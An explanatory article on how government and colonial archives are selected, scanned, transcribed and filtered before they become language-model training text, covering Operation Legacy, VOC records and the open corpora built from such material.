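# What Language Models Learn from State and Colonial Archives

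## Government and colonial archives as training text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text. State and colonial officials wrote some of this text in order to govern. It includes laws, court rulings, parliamentary debates, patents and departmental reports, as well as older material from libraries and archives, some of it from the centuries when European states and their trading companies ruled much of Asia, Africa and the Americas. Developers like these documents because they are plentiful, carefully written and mostly free of copyright.

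### Records, archives and publications

A British district officer in East Africa in 1910, responsible for taxes, order and minor justice in his district, might write to his provincial commissioner that a village has refused to pay its hut tax. His letter is a record, which is a document that someone makes or receives in the course of an activity and keeps as evidence of it. A clerk puts the letter in a numbered file with the reply and the earlier complaints, and the file joins a series, such as the province's correspondence on taxation. Years later an archivist decides whether the series is worth keeping permanently, a decision called appraisal. If it is, the series becomes part of a state archive. "State archive" means both the records a government or its agencies keep permanently and the institution that holds them.

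Archivists keep all of one creator's records together in their original order, as a fonds, because a single letter makes little sense without the ones around it. They also document the records' archival provenance, which covers who created them, for what purpose, and how they were kept and passed on.

If a member of parliament in London asks a minister about the same tax, Hansard, the official report of debates, prints the exchange. Hansard is an official publication, edited for the public and held by many libraries, while the only copy of the officer's letter is in one box. "Official text" is the wider term for anything written by or for a public authority, including both the letter and the printed debate.

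An archive is colonial if a ruling power, or a company acting for it, made the records in the course of governing people it had subjected. Age and location do not determine this. A file on Kenya qualifies even if it never left an office in London, but a newspaper that settlers printed in Nairobi for other settlers does not, even if its outlook was colonial. Records of chartered companies count because these companies governed. In 1602 the States General, the assembly of the Dutch Republic, chartered the Dutch East India Company, giving it a monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope and the right to make treaties, build forts and keep soldiers there. The company went on to rule Batavia (now Jakarta), the Banda Islands and coastal Sri Lanka, where it ran courts and traded in enslaved people. Its papers are therefore both business and government records. When it collapsed at the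 end of the eighteenth century, the Dutch state took over its possessions.

### How a model learns from a corpus

A corpus is the collection of text that developers use to train a model. Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. English averages roughly 1.3 tokens per word, and most other languages average more. Every developer splits text a little differently, so token counts from two projects are only roughly comparable.

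Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), a penalty that is larger when the model gives the actual next token xₜ a lower probability. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this teaches the model grammar, facts and style together. If a district officer's report in the training text calls villagers "insolent", the adjustment makes the model more likely to predict "insolent" in similar sentences, and no step in the procedure checks whether the villagers were insolent.

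Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of text. A developer might fine-tune a model on court rulings to build a legal assistant.

Post-training is the stage after pretraining that makes a model follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. It usually combines fine-tuning on example conversations with methods that reward preferred answers. Official text matters mostly during pretraining, though both stages shape what a user sees.

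### Why developers want official text

The most obvious reason to train on government text is copyright. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, set out to train models only on text that is openly licensed or in the public domain, meaning that no one holds copyright in it. Governments supplied a lot of this text. US law gives no copyright in what federal employees write as part of their duties, and the British parliament lets people reuse Hansard under a permissive licence. Old books enter the public domain when their copyright expires. Archives are more complicated because a government file can contain letters from private people whose heirs still hold rights.

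Web text, the alternative to these archives, has become harder to use. Authors and publishers are suing AI companies over it, and *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that website terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, a widely used collection of web pages.

Kandpal and colleagues value government and legal text for its formal argument, legal reasoning and procedural language. Its length is also useful, because models need to train on long documents to learn to handle them. Reports, rulings and bound volumes are often long enough for this, but web pages rarely are.

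Official text makes poor training data on its own. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on seven corpora, using 28 billion tokens from each, and tested them on seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The model trained on KL3M, which consists almost entirely of government documents, had the lowest average score, 36.2%. The model trained on their own mixed corpus scored 40.8%, and the one trained on FineWeb, a filtered web crawl, scored 43.7%. Developers therefore have reason to combine official text with other sources, so researchers have to look for its influence in models trained on a mixture.

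### Open corpora

Government text makes up a substantial share of two open corpora. The Common Pile, released in June 2025, holds about 7,558 gigabytes of text from 30 sources before filtering. Government and legal text accounts for 1,172 gigabytes, or 15.5%. That is about 290 billion tokens at roughly four bytes per token, the ratio in the mixture that Kandpal and colleagues used for training. Common Corpus is larger and multilingual, with just under 2 trillion tokens. Its Open Government collection has 407 billion, about a fifth of the total.

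| Corpus | Official text in it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | US patents and applications | 1,003 GB |
| | US court decisions | 78 GB |
| | US Government Publishing Office (hearings, budgets, the Federal Register) | 75 GB |
| | UK Hansard | 10 GB |
| | US regulatory documents | 6 GB |
| Common Corpus | US Patent and Trademark Office | 201 billion tokens |
| | European Union law and publications | 104 billion tokens |
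| | US court decisions and filings | 36 billion tokens |
| | French official publications | 25 billion tokens |
| | Company reports, tenders and trade documents | 23 billion tokens |
| | United Nations and OECD | 2 billion tokens |

Patents make up 86% of the government and legal text in the Common Pile, and the patent office supplies about half of Open Government. A patent counts as official text because an inventor's lawyer writes it for a public authority, but it has little to do with how a state describes the people it rules. Without patents, the official text in the Common Pile shrinks to 169 gigabytes, a little over 2% of the full dataset.

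Neither the Common Pile nor Common Corpus lists the records of a colonial administration among its sources. The closest material is a small set of documents from the European Union's historical archives and from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the post-war trade body, whose documents run from 1946 to 1996. Text from the period of colonial rule comes from other sources. The Commons debates in the Common Pile begin in 1918, so they cover the last decades of British rule in India and most of Africa. Open Culture, the largest collection in Common Corpus at 886 billion tokens, consists of old books and newspapers, including 12.6 billion tokens of newspapers from New Zealand and the Pacific. Langlais and colleagues divide it by language and type of publication, so a colonial government's printed report would be grouped with the books and not labelled separately. Other corpora draw on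 public collections in a similar way, including the one Dutch research institutes assembled for their GPT-NL model.

Langlais and colleagues attach a few facts to each document, such as its date, title, licence and "creator". They use "creator" for whichever institution published, collected or curated the text, whereas an archivist would reserve the word for the office that produced the document. If a developer places facts like these beside the text during training, they act as a source label. Dataset documentation is a written account of a dataset's contents, construction and intended uses.

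The proportions change again at the scale of commercial models. Langlais and colleagues report that the publicly documented models of 2025 trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Adding all of Open Government once to such a run would increase the number of training tokens by between 1% and 3%.

### Library releases

Libraries have begun to publish their holdings as training data. The most prominent release so far is Institutional Books, from the Institutional Data Initiative, a group at the Harvard Law School Library that works with libraries and government agencies. The group started with the 1,075,899 volumes that Google had scanned at Harvard since 2006, according to the technical report *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025). It checked the rights in each volume and released 983,004 of them, about 242 billion tokens, in June 2025. Leppert, Cargnelutti and Brobston report in *A new paradigm for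 publishing library collections* that 60% of the volumes exceed 100,000 tokens and nearly half the collection is in English. Version 1.0 is open to anyone who accepts its early-access terms.

Most of these library books are not official text. But their publication dates peak between 1880 and 1910, when European empires were close to their greatest extent, and a research library that bought heavily in those years would have acquired gazetteers, census reports and the memoirs of colonial officials. It is hard to tell how many such books the collection holds, because the release sorts its volumes into twenty broad subject classes that do not separate government publications from others. The publication dates also make the collection useful for historical language models, which developers train only on text from before a chosen year.

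In March 2025 the Boston Public Library (2025) announced that it would digitise hundreds of thousands of historical government documents, with the Harvard group as a partner and support from OpenAI. The documents go back to the early 1800s. According to Michigan Public's *Boston Public Library aims to increase access to a vast historic archive*, an NPR story from 2025, they include congressional reports, oral histories and surveys of industries and communities, and could previously be seen only in person. Nineteenth-century congressional publications commonly include reports on the government of Native American peoples, so a collection of this kind can contain colonial text even without material on overseas colonies.

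Boston Public Library's *Meeting of the Trustees as a Corporation and Administrative Agency* (2025) records staff telling the board in March 2025 that the library keeps control of the material and OpenAI may train on it. A year later, according to the library's *Meeting of the Trustees Finance and Audit Committee* (2026), staff added that OpenAI would get no exclusive access and would fetch documents through the same public interfaces as everyone else. OpenAI therefore benefits from the scans being made, but so do its competitors. Some librarians remain wary. Michael Hanegan, co-author of a book on generative AI and libraries, told NPR that Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast conflicts with a profession built on access and transparency.

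Staff scan each item by hand, at 300 to 400 pages an hour, and progress has been slow. By March 2026 the pilot covered about 5,000 items and just over a million pages, according to draft minutes in Boston Public Library's *Annual Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026). (The 2025 minutes give "1 million items" for the pilot, probably meaning pages.) The trustees accepted $100,000 from OpenAI at the March meeting, with another $100,000 in product credits on offer. The plan was to evaluate the pilot before any full production. If government documents average about as many words per page as Harvard's books, a million pages would yield about 600 million tokens, less than a six-hundredth of Open Government. The government documents that the library has never catalogued would be more valuable. Staff told the finance committee that these make up a significant part of its holdings.

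The dataset that the partnership produced in September 2026 consists of newspapers. Eben English (2026) reports in *Historical newspapers dataset released* that it contains 1.47 million scanned pages from 1795 to 1930 and more than 16 billion tokens, and lists AI training among its expected uses.

### Copies on the open web

Official text also reaches models without anyone choosing it. Parliaments post their debates, legal sites republish rulings, and historians put transcribed letters online. Programs that crawl the web for training data collect these pages, though they seem to miss a good deal. Langlais and colleagues compared Common Corpus with the thousand largest web domains in FineWeb and found that fewer than 2% of pages overlapped. They attribute part of the difference to file format, because crawlers mostly gather ordinary web pages, while much of Common Corpus came from large sets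 of PDF files. Public bodies tend to post long documents as PDFs. The amount of official text used to train the leading commercial models is unknown because their developers do not publish full lists of sources.

### Facts and values

A language model trained on government and colonial archives learns only from the text that survives, which can give it an incomplete picture of the facts. For example, a 1910 tax file might contain an officer's account of villagers refusing to pay, and perhaps the sum owed, but nothing from the villagers explaining their reasons. Archivists call the absence of people, events or views from the surviving record an archival silence.

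A model may learn values from these archives along with facts. Officials write in an institutional voice, using their organisation's vocabulary, categories and sentence forms. They call a refusal to pay "unrest" and a punitive raid "the restoration of order". A model has to learn such phrases to predict the documents that contain them, but it may or may not also adopt the officials' judgments.

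## Which records survive and become machine-readable

A model can learn from a government file only if someone wrote it, kept it, opened it to readers, scanned it and transcribed it. Most files don't get through all these steps. The Haitian historian Michel-Rolph Trouillot described a similar sequence in *Silencing the Past*, his book on how historians came to neglect the Haitian Revolution. As Luthra, Todorov and colleagues (2022) summarise it, a silence can enter when someone records a fact, when an archive takes in the record, when a researcher retrieves it, and when people later decide what was significant.

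Some kinds of record drop out at higher rates than others, and these differences multiply from one stage to the next. The remaining text is therefore a small and unrepresentative sample of what people once wrote.

### What gets written down

Officials mostly wrote down what they needed to govern or trade. In the records of the Dutch East India Company (VOC), administrators, merchants and slave owners decided what was worth noting. Luthra and colleagues point out that these people made those decisions in their own interest and did not always know the local situation well. Europeans made up only about 7% of Batavia's population in 1680, and in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries about half of the city's inhabitants were enslaved.

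Some offices recorded a wider range of people. Batavia's notaries, who drew up wills and other deeds, had to serve anyone who came to them, including Asian residents and enslaved people. Most of the people in their papers belonged to the city's Asian underclass. The Indonesian National Archives hold about 1,160 metres of notarial papers, from 111 notaries in Batavia and some in other settlements.

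Repression also produced testimony. After an uprising of enslaved people that began in 1763 in Berbice, a Dutch colony in what is now Guyana, officials interrogated those involved. The historian Marjoleine Kars used 900 of these testimonies in her book on the revolt, and argues that we can learn about the speakers' own experiences from them, even though the speakers were under pressure. But the interrogators chose the questions, and a clerk wrote down the answers.

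Some people also had reason to stay out of the record, such as an East African family that hid its hut from the tax collector in 1910. Hegarty (2022), who studied silences in national web archives, argues that archivists should not assume every silence is a gap to fill, because an absence can reflect people's own choices about where they appear. A developer who treats missing text only as a shortage would overlook those choices.

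### Theories of appraisal

Archivists have argued for a century about who should decide which records to keep. Hilary Jenkinson, of Britain's Public Record Office, thought administrators should decide what to destroy, based on their own business needs. In *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922), he reasoned that an office's papers are trustworthy because the office accumulated them in doing its work, with no thought of historians. If an archivist chose among them by guessing what historians would want, personal judgment would replace the office's needs and the papers would lose their impartiality. Jenkinson therefore saw the archivist as a custodian of whatever arrived.

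Theodore Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, faced far more paper because the federal government had grown enormously during the Depression and the Second World War. In the 1950s he accepted that archivists had to select records, and he gave them criteria. A record has primary value for the office that made it and may have secondary value for everyone else. Secondary value can be evidential, meaning what the record reveals about how the office was organised and worked, or informational, meaning what it contains about people, places and subjects. The 1910 tax file has evidential value because it documents how a provincial administration dealt with refusal. If it also lists the households in the village, it has informational value for the villagers' descendants. The National Archives' *What is Appraisal?* (2022), the guidance that British departments follow, still uses the terms "evidential"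 and "informational" value.

Schellenberg's approach requires someone to judge the records themselves, which becomes impractical when a department has millions of them. From around 1990, Terry Cook and colleagues at Canada's national archives developed macroappraisal, which starts with the functions of government. The archivist first asks which programmes mattered, which offices ran them, and where citizens dealt with, resisted or changed them. The archivist looks at records only after that, mostly to confirm that the chosen series document those dealings. The British guidance similarly recommends judging whole groups of records by the context in which officials created or used them.

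Under Jenkinson's approach, the tax file survives if the provincial office still needs it. Schellenberg would have an archivist judge the value of its contents. Cook would keep it if taxation was a point of conflict between the colonial state and its subjects, which it clearly was. Cook's method gives subjects the best chance of appearing in the archive, but only where they came into contact with a government programme.

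### How much archives keep

Archives keep only a small share of government records. The National Archives' *The records we hold* puts the share of British government records chosen for permanent preservation at around 5%. According to its own *What is the National Archives and Records Administration?*, the American agency (NARA) keeps 1% to 3% of the documents that the federal government creates. Rock's *A Brief History of Record Management at the National Archives* (2016) puts the British share lower, with some 98% of files destroyed over the years.

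While working on an official history of criminal justice, Paul Rock wondered why so many of the papers were gone. Much of the reason was that files accumulated faster than the Public Record Office, the predecessor of The National Archives, could house them. From the 1950s, officials and politicians put the cost of storage ahead of the unpredictable needs of future historians. In 1954 a committee under James Grigg recommended reviewing files twice. After about five years, departments would discard those they no longer needed, and at 25 years a second review would consider the historical value of the rest. The first review was close to Jenkinson's principle, since files that a department no longer needed never reached the second.

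The criteria for keeping records favour the top of an organisation. The UK National Archives' *Records collection policy* gives priority to records of policy, legislation and decision-making, such as the papers of Cabinet committees. It allows for case files that contain extensive information about people's lives and add substantially to public knowledge, but excludes routine case files and internal administration. Departments destroy most of what the archive does not select. The British tax authority, HMRC, keeps records of its policies and of high-profile cases that affect large numbers of people or change a policy. By that standard, a file on one village's refusal to pay tax would not be kept unless the refusal spread. In the United States, NARA's *Appraisal Policy of the National Archives* similarly states that much of the extensive information the government collects about people, places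 and social conditions has no archival value.

These rules are sensible for an institution with limited shelving, which doesn't need to keep every receipt for pencils, NARA's own example of a record to destroy. But most people's contact with the state is recorded in routine case files. A farmer who applied for a licence or contested a fine is more likely to appear in those files than in a Cabinet paper.

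The percentages describe modern central government. They should not be applied to a district office in 1910, because colonial administrations kept and lost papers under different rules.

### Operation Legacy

Jenkinson trusted the office that made the records to decide which of them to destroy. That trust is hardest to defend when the office has something to hide, as British colonial administrations did in the years before independence.

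As each territory approached independence, officials had to decide which papers to destroy, leave for the new government or ship to Britain, according to *The Migrated Archives* (2011), an internal review for the Foreign Office by Anthony Cary, a former diplomat. The Colonial Office told administrations to withhold papers that might embarrass the British government. They were also to withhold papers that might compromise intelligence sources or that the new ministers might use "unethically", according to History Workshop, an online history magazine. Imperial & Global Forum's *Destroying and Doctoring the Empire’s Past* (2025) recounts how the destruction and removal of such papers became known as Operation Legacy.

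One of the surviving instructions for destroying records required officials to burn papers to ash and then break up the ashes. Officials in Kenya could instead pack documents into weighted crates and sink them in deep water, far from the coast and away from any current. In Malaya the process was more haphazard, and fairly junior staff sometimes chose what to burn and what to send to London.

About 20,000 files from some 40 former colonies reached Britain. The government stored them at a repository in Hayes and, from 1994, at Hanslope Park, a secure Foreign Office site near Milton Keynes. For years it denied having them. They became public through a court case brought by Kenyans whom colonial authorities had detained during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s. In 2011 the Foreign Office told Parliament that it had become aware of the collection's significance that January, through searches for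 the case.

Historians doubted that the files had just been forgotten. *Covering Up the Dark Side of Decolonisation* (Imperial & Global Forum, 2013) reports David Anderson's point that an archive can easily misplace one file but not more than 100 feet of them. A further 1.2 million Foreign Office files then turned up at the same site. There is also some evidence of confusion, as one stack was labelled "Hayes Classified Archive" and some staff assumed they were holding it for another agency. Yet officials occasionally consulted the files, including for information about the treatment of the Chagos Islanders, whom Britain had removed from their homes in the Indian Ocean. Neglect may explain why the files stayed in storage so long, but not why officials took them in the first place.

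The files are now at The National Archives in London, in series FCO 141. Mandy Banton, who used to work there, notes that such records can provide the basic evidence that individuals need to assert their rights. The destroyed files are harder to assess. The Colonial Office would have had inventories of what its officials destroyed, but according to History Workshop's *Britain’s Secret Archive of Decolonisation*, these lists were missing from the public domain.

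In 2002 the anthropologist Ann Laura Stoler proposed that historians treat a colonial archive as a subject of study as well as a source, asking why officials collected certain facts, how they sorted them and what they took to be true. The rules for Operation Legacy, for example, show what British officials feared others would learn. A historian can compare the surviving police files with the order to remove others, but a language model trained on those files would usually have only their text, which would not show that other files had existed.

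Operation Legacy also differs from the other losses described here because it removed officials' own writing. A corpus could contain millions of pages by colonial officials and still lack those on detention and intelligence, and measuring the amount of official text would not reveal the gap.

### Open and closed files

British departments must transfer the records they select by the time the records are 20 years old. The limit was 30 years until the government began phasing in a reform in 2013, according to The National Archives' *Public records system*. Most records arrive open to the public, but some arrive closed for reasons such as containing distressing personal information or because their release could damage national security or international relations. A department can also ask to keep a record beyond the deadline, usually for up to ten years at a time, and an independent advisory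 council reviews these requests.

Closure can protect the people in a file as well as the officials who wrote it. It may also delay the release of the very records that would complicate an official account. The colonial files went through the same process. The government published statistics on the parts it withheld at the request of Tony Badger, the historian appointed as independent reviewer of the release. The statistics are on the Foreign Office's *Colonial administration files* page.

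A record can be open to the public without being online. One file in FCO 141 covers the history of the removed records and the disposal of classified colonial material. Anyone can read it in London or order a copy, but The National Archives' *Migrated records* catalogue entry lists it as unavailable online. *A legacy of suspicion* (2023), a journal article on the collection, ends by discussing a new programme at The National Archives that aims to open these files to the national archives of the countries they came from.

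### What gets scanned

Archives have scanned only a small part of what they keep. The UK National Archives' *What's online* puts the share online at "over 5%". NARA's *National Archives by the Numbers* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the US archives held 13.5 billion pieces of paper and had put about 500 million digitised pages in their catalogue. That is roughly 3.7%, or less if many of the sheets have writing on both sides. In the early 2010s, the US total was around 300,000 digitised pages.

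Multiplying these shares by the retention rates gives a rough idea of the combined loss. If 5% of British records survive and 5% of those are online, about one in every 400 records created is online. The American figures give between one in 900 and one in 2,700. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the retention rates describe modern selection while the holdings go back centuries, and the archives count records, sheets and pages differently.

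Verne Harris, a South African archivist, reached a similar conclusion without doing a calculation. Writing in 2002 about apartheid-era state archives, he said that archives offer "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver" of the past. Officials had destroyed records deliberately and by accident before archivists selected what to keep.

Family historians strongly influence what gets scanned because they will pay for it. The genealogy company Ancestry has scanned more than 22 million images from British military service records, while The National Archives' own staff made about 2.5 million images of all kinds in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). Commercial partners have also digitised British census records and passenger lists. In the United States, partners such as Ancestry and FamilySearch had supplied more than 153 million of about 200 million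 digitised pages by 2022, according to NARA.

As a result, the records of many ordinary people whom archivists might have passed over in appraisal are more likely to be scanned, provided that their descendants live in countries with a market for genealogy. A British private of 1916 is much more likely to appear online than an African porter who carried supplies for the same army. Even the private's file may be unavailable to a model, because the partners usually charge for access and web crawlers cannot read pages behind a paywall. The file also consists largely of forms, which contain names and dates but little prose.

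Partial scanning can therefore reinforce a collection's existing emphases. The LAHP talk abstract *Noisy Chatbots, Silent Archives, and the Illusion of Interoperability* warns that training on incomplete digitised collections makes already visible material "hyper-visible". The National Archives' *Strategy 2025–2030* includes making its holdings usable by AI systems, but it plans to widen access mainly through targeted scanning and scanning on demand, which both depend on someone knowing what to ask for.

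### Transcribing the Dutch East India Company papers

A scan is a picture of a page, so a text model can't use it until the words are transcribed. Older archives are mostly handwritten. Software can now read a good deal of historical handwriting, and the Dutch colonial archives are among the largest collections archivists have used it on.

The National Archives of the Netherlands and a regional archive set out to transcribe 2 million pages of Dutch East India Company (VOC) papers from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and Dutch notarial deeds, mainly from the nineteenth. According to the National Archives' *6000 ground truth of VOC and notarial deeds*, a team transcribed about 6,000 randomly chosen scans by hand and used them to train a handwriting model, which then transcribed the rest. The archivists later ran the model, without further training, on a million more scans concerning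 the Dutch West India Company, which operated in the Atlantic. The model reads more than 90% of characters correctly.

The usual measure of such software is the character error rate:

CER = (i + s + d) / n × 100

Here n is the number of characters, including spaces, and i, s and d are the fewest insertions, substitutions and deletions needed to turn the software's output into the correct text. For the model used on the VOC wills, the Dutch archives reported a rate of 5.3 on one test set and 7.3 on a separate sample. A later version had a 4.1% error rate on its validation pages, according to the National Archives of the Netherlands' *Dutch Handwriting 17th-19th century*.

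Errors at these rates damage many words. If they fell at random, a six-letter word would have about a 63% chance of coming out intact at the 7.3% rate, since (1 − 0.073)⁶ ≈ 0.63, and about a 78% chance at 4.1%. In practice errors cluster on difficult pages, so more words come out intact than this calculation suggests, but some pages are close to unreadable. On one page of a will that Luthra and colleagues reproduce, the software transcribed the surname Jacobs as "lacobs". It also transcribed "Leijffeijgenen", the will's word for enslaved people, as "Leijsfeijgenen", so a search for the correct spelling would miss that passage.

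Accuracy also varies between archives. The Dutch archivists warn that transcriptions of their Guyana series can be poor because the documents are in several languages and in bad condition. Berbice later became part of Guyana, so some of the records where a reader would look for colonised people may be among the most poorly transcribed in the release.

The hand-transcribed pages appear to average about 250 words. If the rest are similar, 3 million pages hold roughly 750 million words, or about a billion tokens. That is very large for a handwritten archive, but only about 0.25 per cent of the size of the Open Government collection in Common Corpus. The release includes the VOC wills kept in the Netherlands but not the notarial archives in Jakarta, where far more of Batavia's Asian residents appear.

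### People missing from the index

Finding aids such as inventories and indexes help readers search an archive, but they can leave out people the records mention. The Dutch archives hold about 10,000 VOC wills on 53,370 pages. Dutch archivists indexed the people who made these wills in the nineteenth century, but Luthra and colleagues found that the index lists only European men. It omits wives who made joint wills with their husbands, and everyone else the wills mention.

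The page with the misread words comes from the will of Thiberius Domingo, a company bookkeeper who was ill in bed when he dictated it. He freed two enslaved people, Poedak and Bermoela, on condition that they join the Reformed Church. His heir was his eleven-month-old adopted son, whose mother was Poedak. If the boy died before he came of age or married, Poedak, Domingo's nephew and a free Christian widow named Agar Jacobs would share the estate equally. An index of men who made wills could list Domingo, but people searching it for Poedak would not find her.

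Luthra and colleagues tried to recover such people with entity recognition, in which software marks every mention of a person, place or organisation. Standard systems look for names, so they would miss many of the people who matter here. A clerk might refer to someone simply as "the male slave", so the researchers also marked unnamed people. They recorded each person's gender, legal status and role in the will, but only where these were explicit in the text.

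Their annotators made 68,429 annotations on 2,193 pages, about 4% of the collection. These include 11,715 mentions of people, of which only about 13% refer to someone making a will. The annotators marked 4,303 mentions as men and 1,232 as women, and could not tell the gender in almost half of all cases. They identified 885 mentions of enslaved people. These figures give some idea of how much the old index left out, although a single person can account for several mentions.

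The researchers then trained several models on most of the annotated pages and tested them on the rest. When partial overlaps counted as matches, the models found 56–59% of all the mentions of people, places and organisations that the annotators had marked (recall), and 69–73% of the models' own marks were correct (precision). When the boundaries had to match exactly, recall fell to about 42%.

It is hard to tell how well the models found enslaved people in particular. Recall for legal status was between 0.60 and 0.66, but that score mostly reflects the 91% of people in the annotations who have no stated status. The human annotators also disagreed fairly often about where a mention began and ended. The models date from 2022, and today's language models would probably do better.

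Better indexes can indirectly affect what a model learns, because historians use them to choose which documents to edit, translate and publish. A developer could also use the indexing software to count who appears in a corpus before training on it. If a developer trains on the whole archive, better indexes don't directly change what the model learns, because the developer doesn't need to look anyone up. *VOC Document Segmentation Dataset* (Smit, 2025) also helps researchers find material without depending on the older finding aids, by marking where each document in the bound VOC volumes begins and ends.

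The work is part of GLOBALISE, a Dutch project that is making VOC papers searchable. Asawari Luthra spent a year with the project as a guest researcher and interviewed archivists, historians, artists and community members. In *When Archives Break Hearts* (2025), she welcomes its search tools and content warnings but argues that better search cannot change whose voices the archive contains. Finding Poedak in Domingo's will is worthwhile, but the will records only his wishes. Luthra also argues that communities should decide whether archives digitise their materials at all. Adding as much text as possible to a corpus would conflict with that.

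### How unequal losses add up

A simple formula describes what all these stages do to the mixture of text in a corpus. Suppose that group g begins with a volume of text V(g), and that a proportion p₁(g) passes the first stage, p₂(g) of the remainder passes the second, and so on for k stages. The group's share of the final corpus is

share(g) = V(g) · p₁(g) · p₂(g) · … · pₖ(g) / Σₕ [ V(h) · p₁(h) · p₂(h) · … · pₖ(h) ]

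where the sum in the denominator runs over all groups h, including g.

The numbers below are invented because nobody has measured these rates for a colonial archive. Officials and colonial subjects each start with 10,000 pages in this example. The subjects' pages might be petitions, letters and local newspapers.

| Stage | Officials' rate | Officials' pages | Subjects' rate | Subjects' pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
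| Written | | 10,000 | | 10,000 |
| Kept | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 500 |
| Scanned | 0.20 | 200 | 0.10 | 50 |
| Transcribed usably | 0.90 | 180 | 0.50 | 25 |

Officials' text makes up 180 of the final 205 pages, or about 88%. At each stage, their text was at most about twice as likely to get through as the subjects' text, but these advantages multiply to 7.2 (2 × 2 × 1.8). The officials' share depends only on the ratios between the groups. If archives kept ten times as much from both, the corpus would be ten times larger, but the officials' share would still be 88%.

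The formula also shows how much a remedy would help. If better handwriting software raised the subjects' transcription rate to 0.90, the officials' share would fall only to 80%, because the earlier losses would remain. The assumption that both groups originally wrote the same amount also favors the subjects. If officials had written nine times as much, their final share would exceed 98%.

Real documents can be harder to classify. The Berbice interrogations contain the words of enslaved people in a document that officials made, so either way of counting them would be partly wrong. The formula also measures only volume, so it does not account for the contents of the files that officials destroyed or removed under Operation Legacy. It also omits the rate at which corpus builders keep transcribed text when they filter it, a choice that some researchers compare to appraisal.

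## How corpus builders select and weight archival text

Once an archive's transcriptions are online, developers decide whether to train on them. They check the licence, detect the language, remove text that software rates as poor or offensive, delete duplicates, and set how many times the model will train on what remains. Most of these steps come from work on web pages, and they can have odd effects on old government records.

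### Filtering compared with appraisal

Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues argue in *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (2024) that corpus builders are doing appraisal, even though they treat it as engineering. Builders judge which texts are worth training on and, like archivists, influence what others can learn from the collection.

Quality filters depend heavily on developers' judgement, and developers often rate a text highly if it resembles Wikipedia or another source they already trust. Desai and colleagues review research that found such filters remove more of the writing of people from poorer, less educated and rural areas. OpenAI built WebText, the corpus behind the early language model GPT-2, from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. It included a page only if the link had earned at least three "karma" points, a rule that would probably have excluded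 a petition in a colonial archive.

These choices can outlast the model they were made for, because builders copy one another's methods and reuse finished corpora. C4, for example, comes from a single April 2019 crawl, which developers have since copied many times. Desai and colleagues add that a text can gain authority just by being in a well-known corpus.

The comparison of corpus builders to archivists is persuasive about the power that builders have, but archivists document the reasons for their choices, as the UK National Archives does in its collection policy. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) observed in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that corpus builders often report which filters they ran but rarely why they chose them. Desai and colleagues found the same, with a few exceptions. For example, the builders of the Pile, an 800-gigabyte English corpus, explained their position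 on copyright and some of their exclusions.

Archivists also judge records in groups, while a filter usually scores each document alone. In the 1910 tax file, the officer's letter, the villagers' complaint and the commissioner's reply make sense together. If software has transcribed the complaint badly, a quality filter might delete it and keep the two official letters, so a model would read only the officials' side of the dispute. Archivists call the removal of individual papers from a file weeding, and automated filtering is closer to weeding than to appraisal. Desai and colleagues' comparison better fits the earlier stage, when builders choose whole collections.

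When a corpus builder wrongly rejects a text, the mistake is easier to reverse than an archive's. Records that an archive rejects may be destroyed, but a text that a builder rejects normally still exists at its source, where another builder can find it.

### Licences

The law limits which texts builders of open corpora can use, even before they consider quality. For Common Corpus, Langlais and colleagues checked the age of books and newspapers and how long ago their authors had died, and they collected cultural heritage material only from institutions in the United States or the European Union. A colonial report in The Hague could therefore be included, but papers in Jakarta or Nairobi could be included only if a US or EU institution held a copy.

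The builders of GPT-NL, a Dutch-English language model, applied a stricter test. The research organisation TNO is developing the model with SURF, an IT cooperative for Dutch universities, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Training began in June 2025, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the openly licensed part of the training text. The builders assume that a language model could legally count as a derivative work of that text, so they exclude text under Creative Commons licences that forbid derivatives or commercial use. They also exclude text under licences that require derivatives to carry the same licence, which rules out Wikipedia.

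The licence requirement also rules out most of the web. The team began with about 2.8 billion Dutch tokens from pages that appeared to have a Creative Commons licence and kept about 40 million, or 1.5%. They verified licences by hand only for websites with more than 250,000 words and dropped every site they had not verified, so smaller websites would have been lost even if they were correctly licensed. The project had originally aimed for at least 500 billion Dutch tokens, according to slides by its product manager, Lensink, in *De waarde van een Nederlands taalmodel*. It ended up with about 61 billion, including text it licensed privately. Licence rules are probably not the only reason for the shortfall, since there is much less Dutch text than English.

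All the works that the project obtained from Dutch archives are at least 100 years old, so they end in about 1925. Because Dutch rule in Indonesia lasted until 1949, the archival text leaves out the last decades of the colony and the war of independence. Present-day government documents, though, are free to use immediately. News publishers have licensed decades of older articles to the project, which may fill some of the gap after 1925.

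Those publishers could negotiate. According to TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), if a publisher withdraws, the project must either keep its content out of the model's answers or continue paying the publisher until a new version is launched. The people officials described in archival records have no such say, because copyright belongs to authors and their heirs. A licence check can confirm that using a colonial file is lawful, but it doesn't address Luthra's argument that communities should decide what happens to their materials.

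### Language and quality filters

The GPT-NL team kept text in Dutch, English, German, Danish and Frisian, so the corpus would exclude a Malay letter in a Dutch colonial file, however well software had transcribed it.

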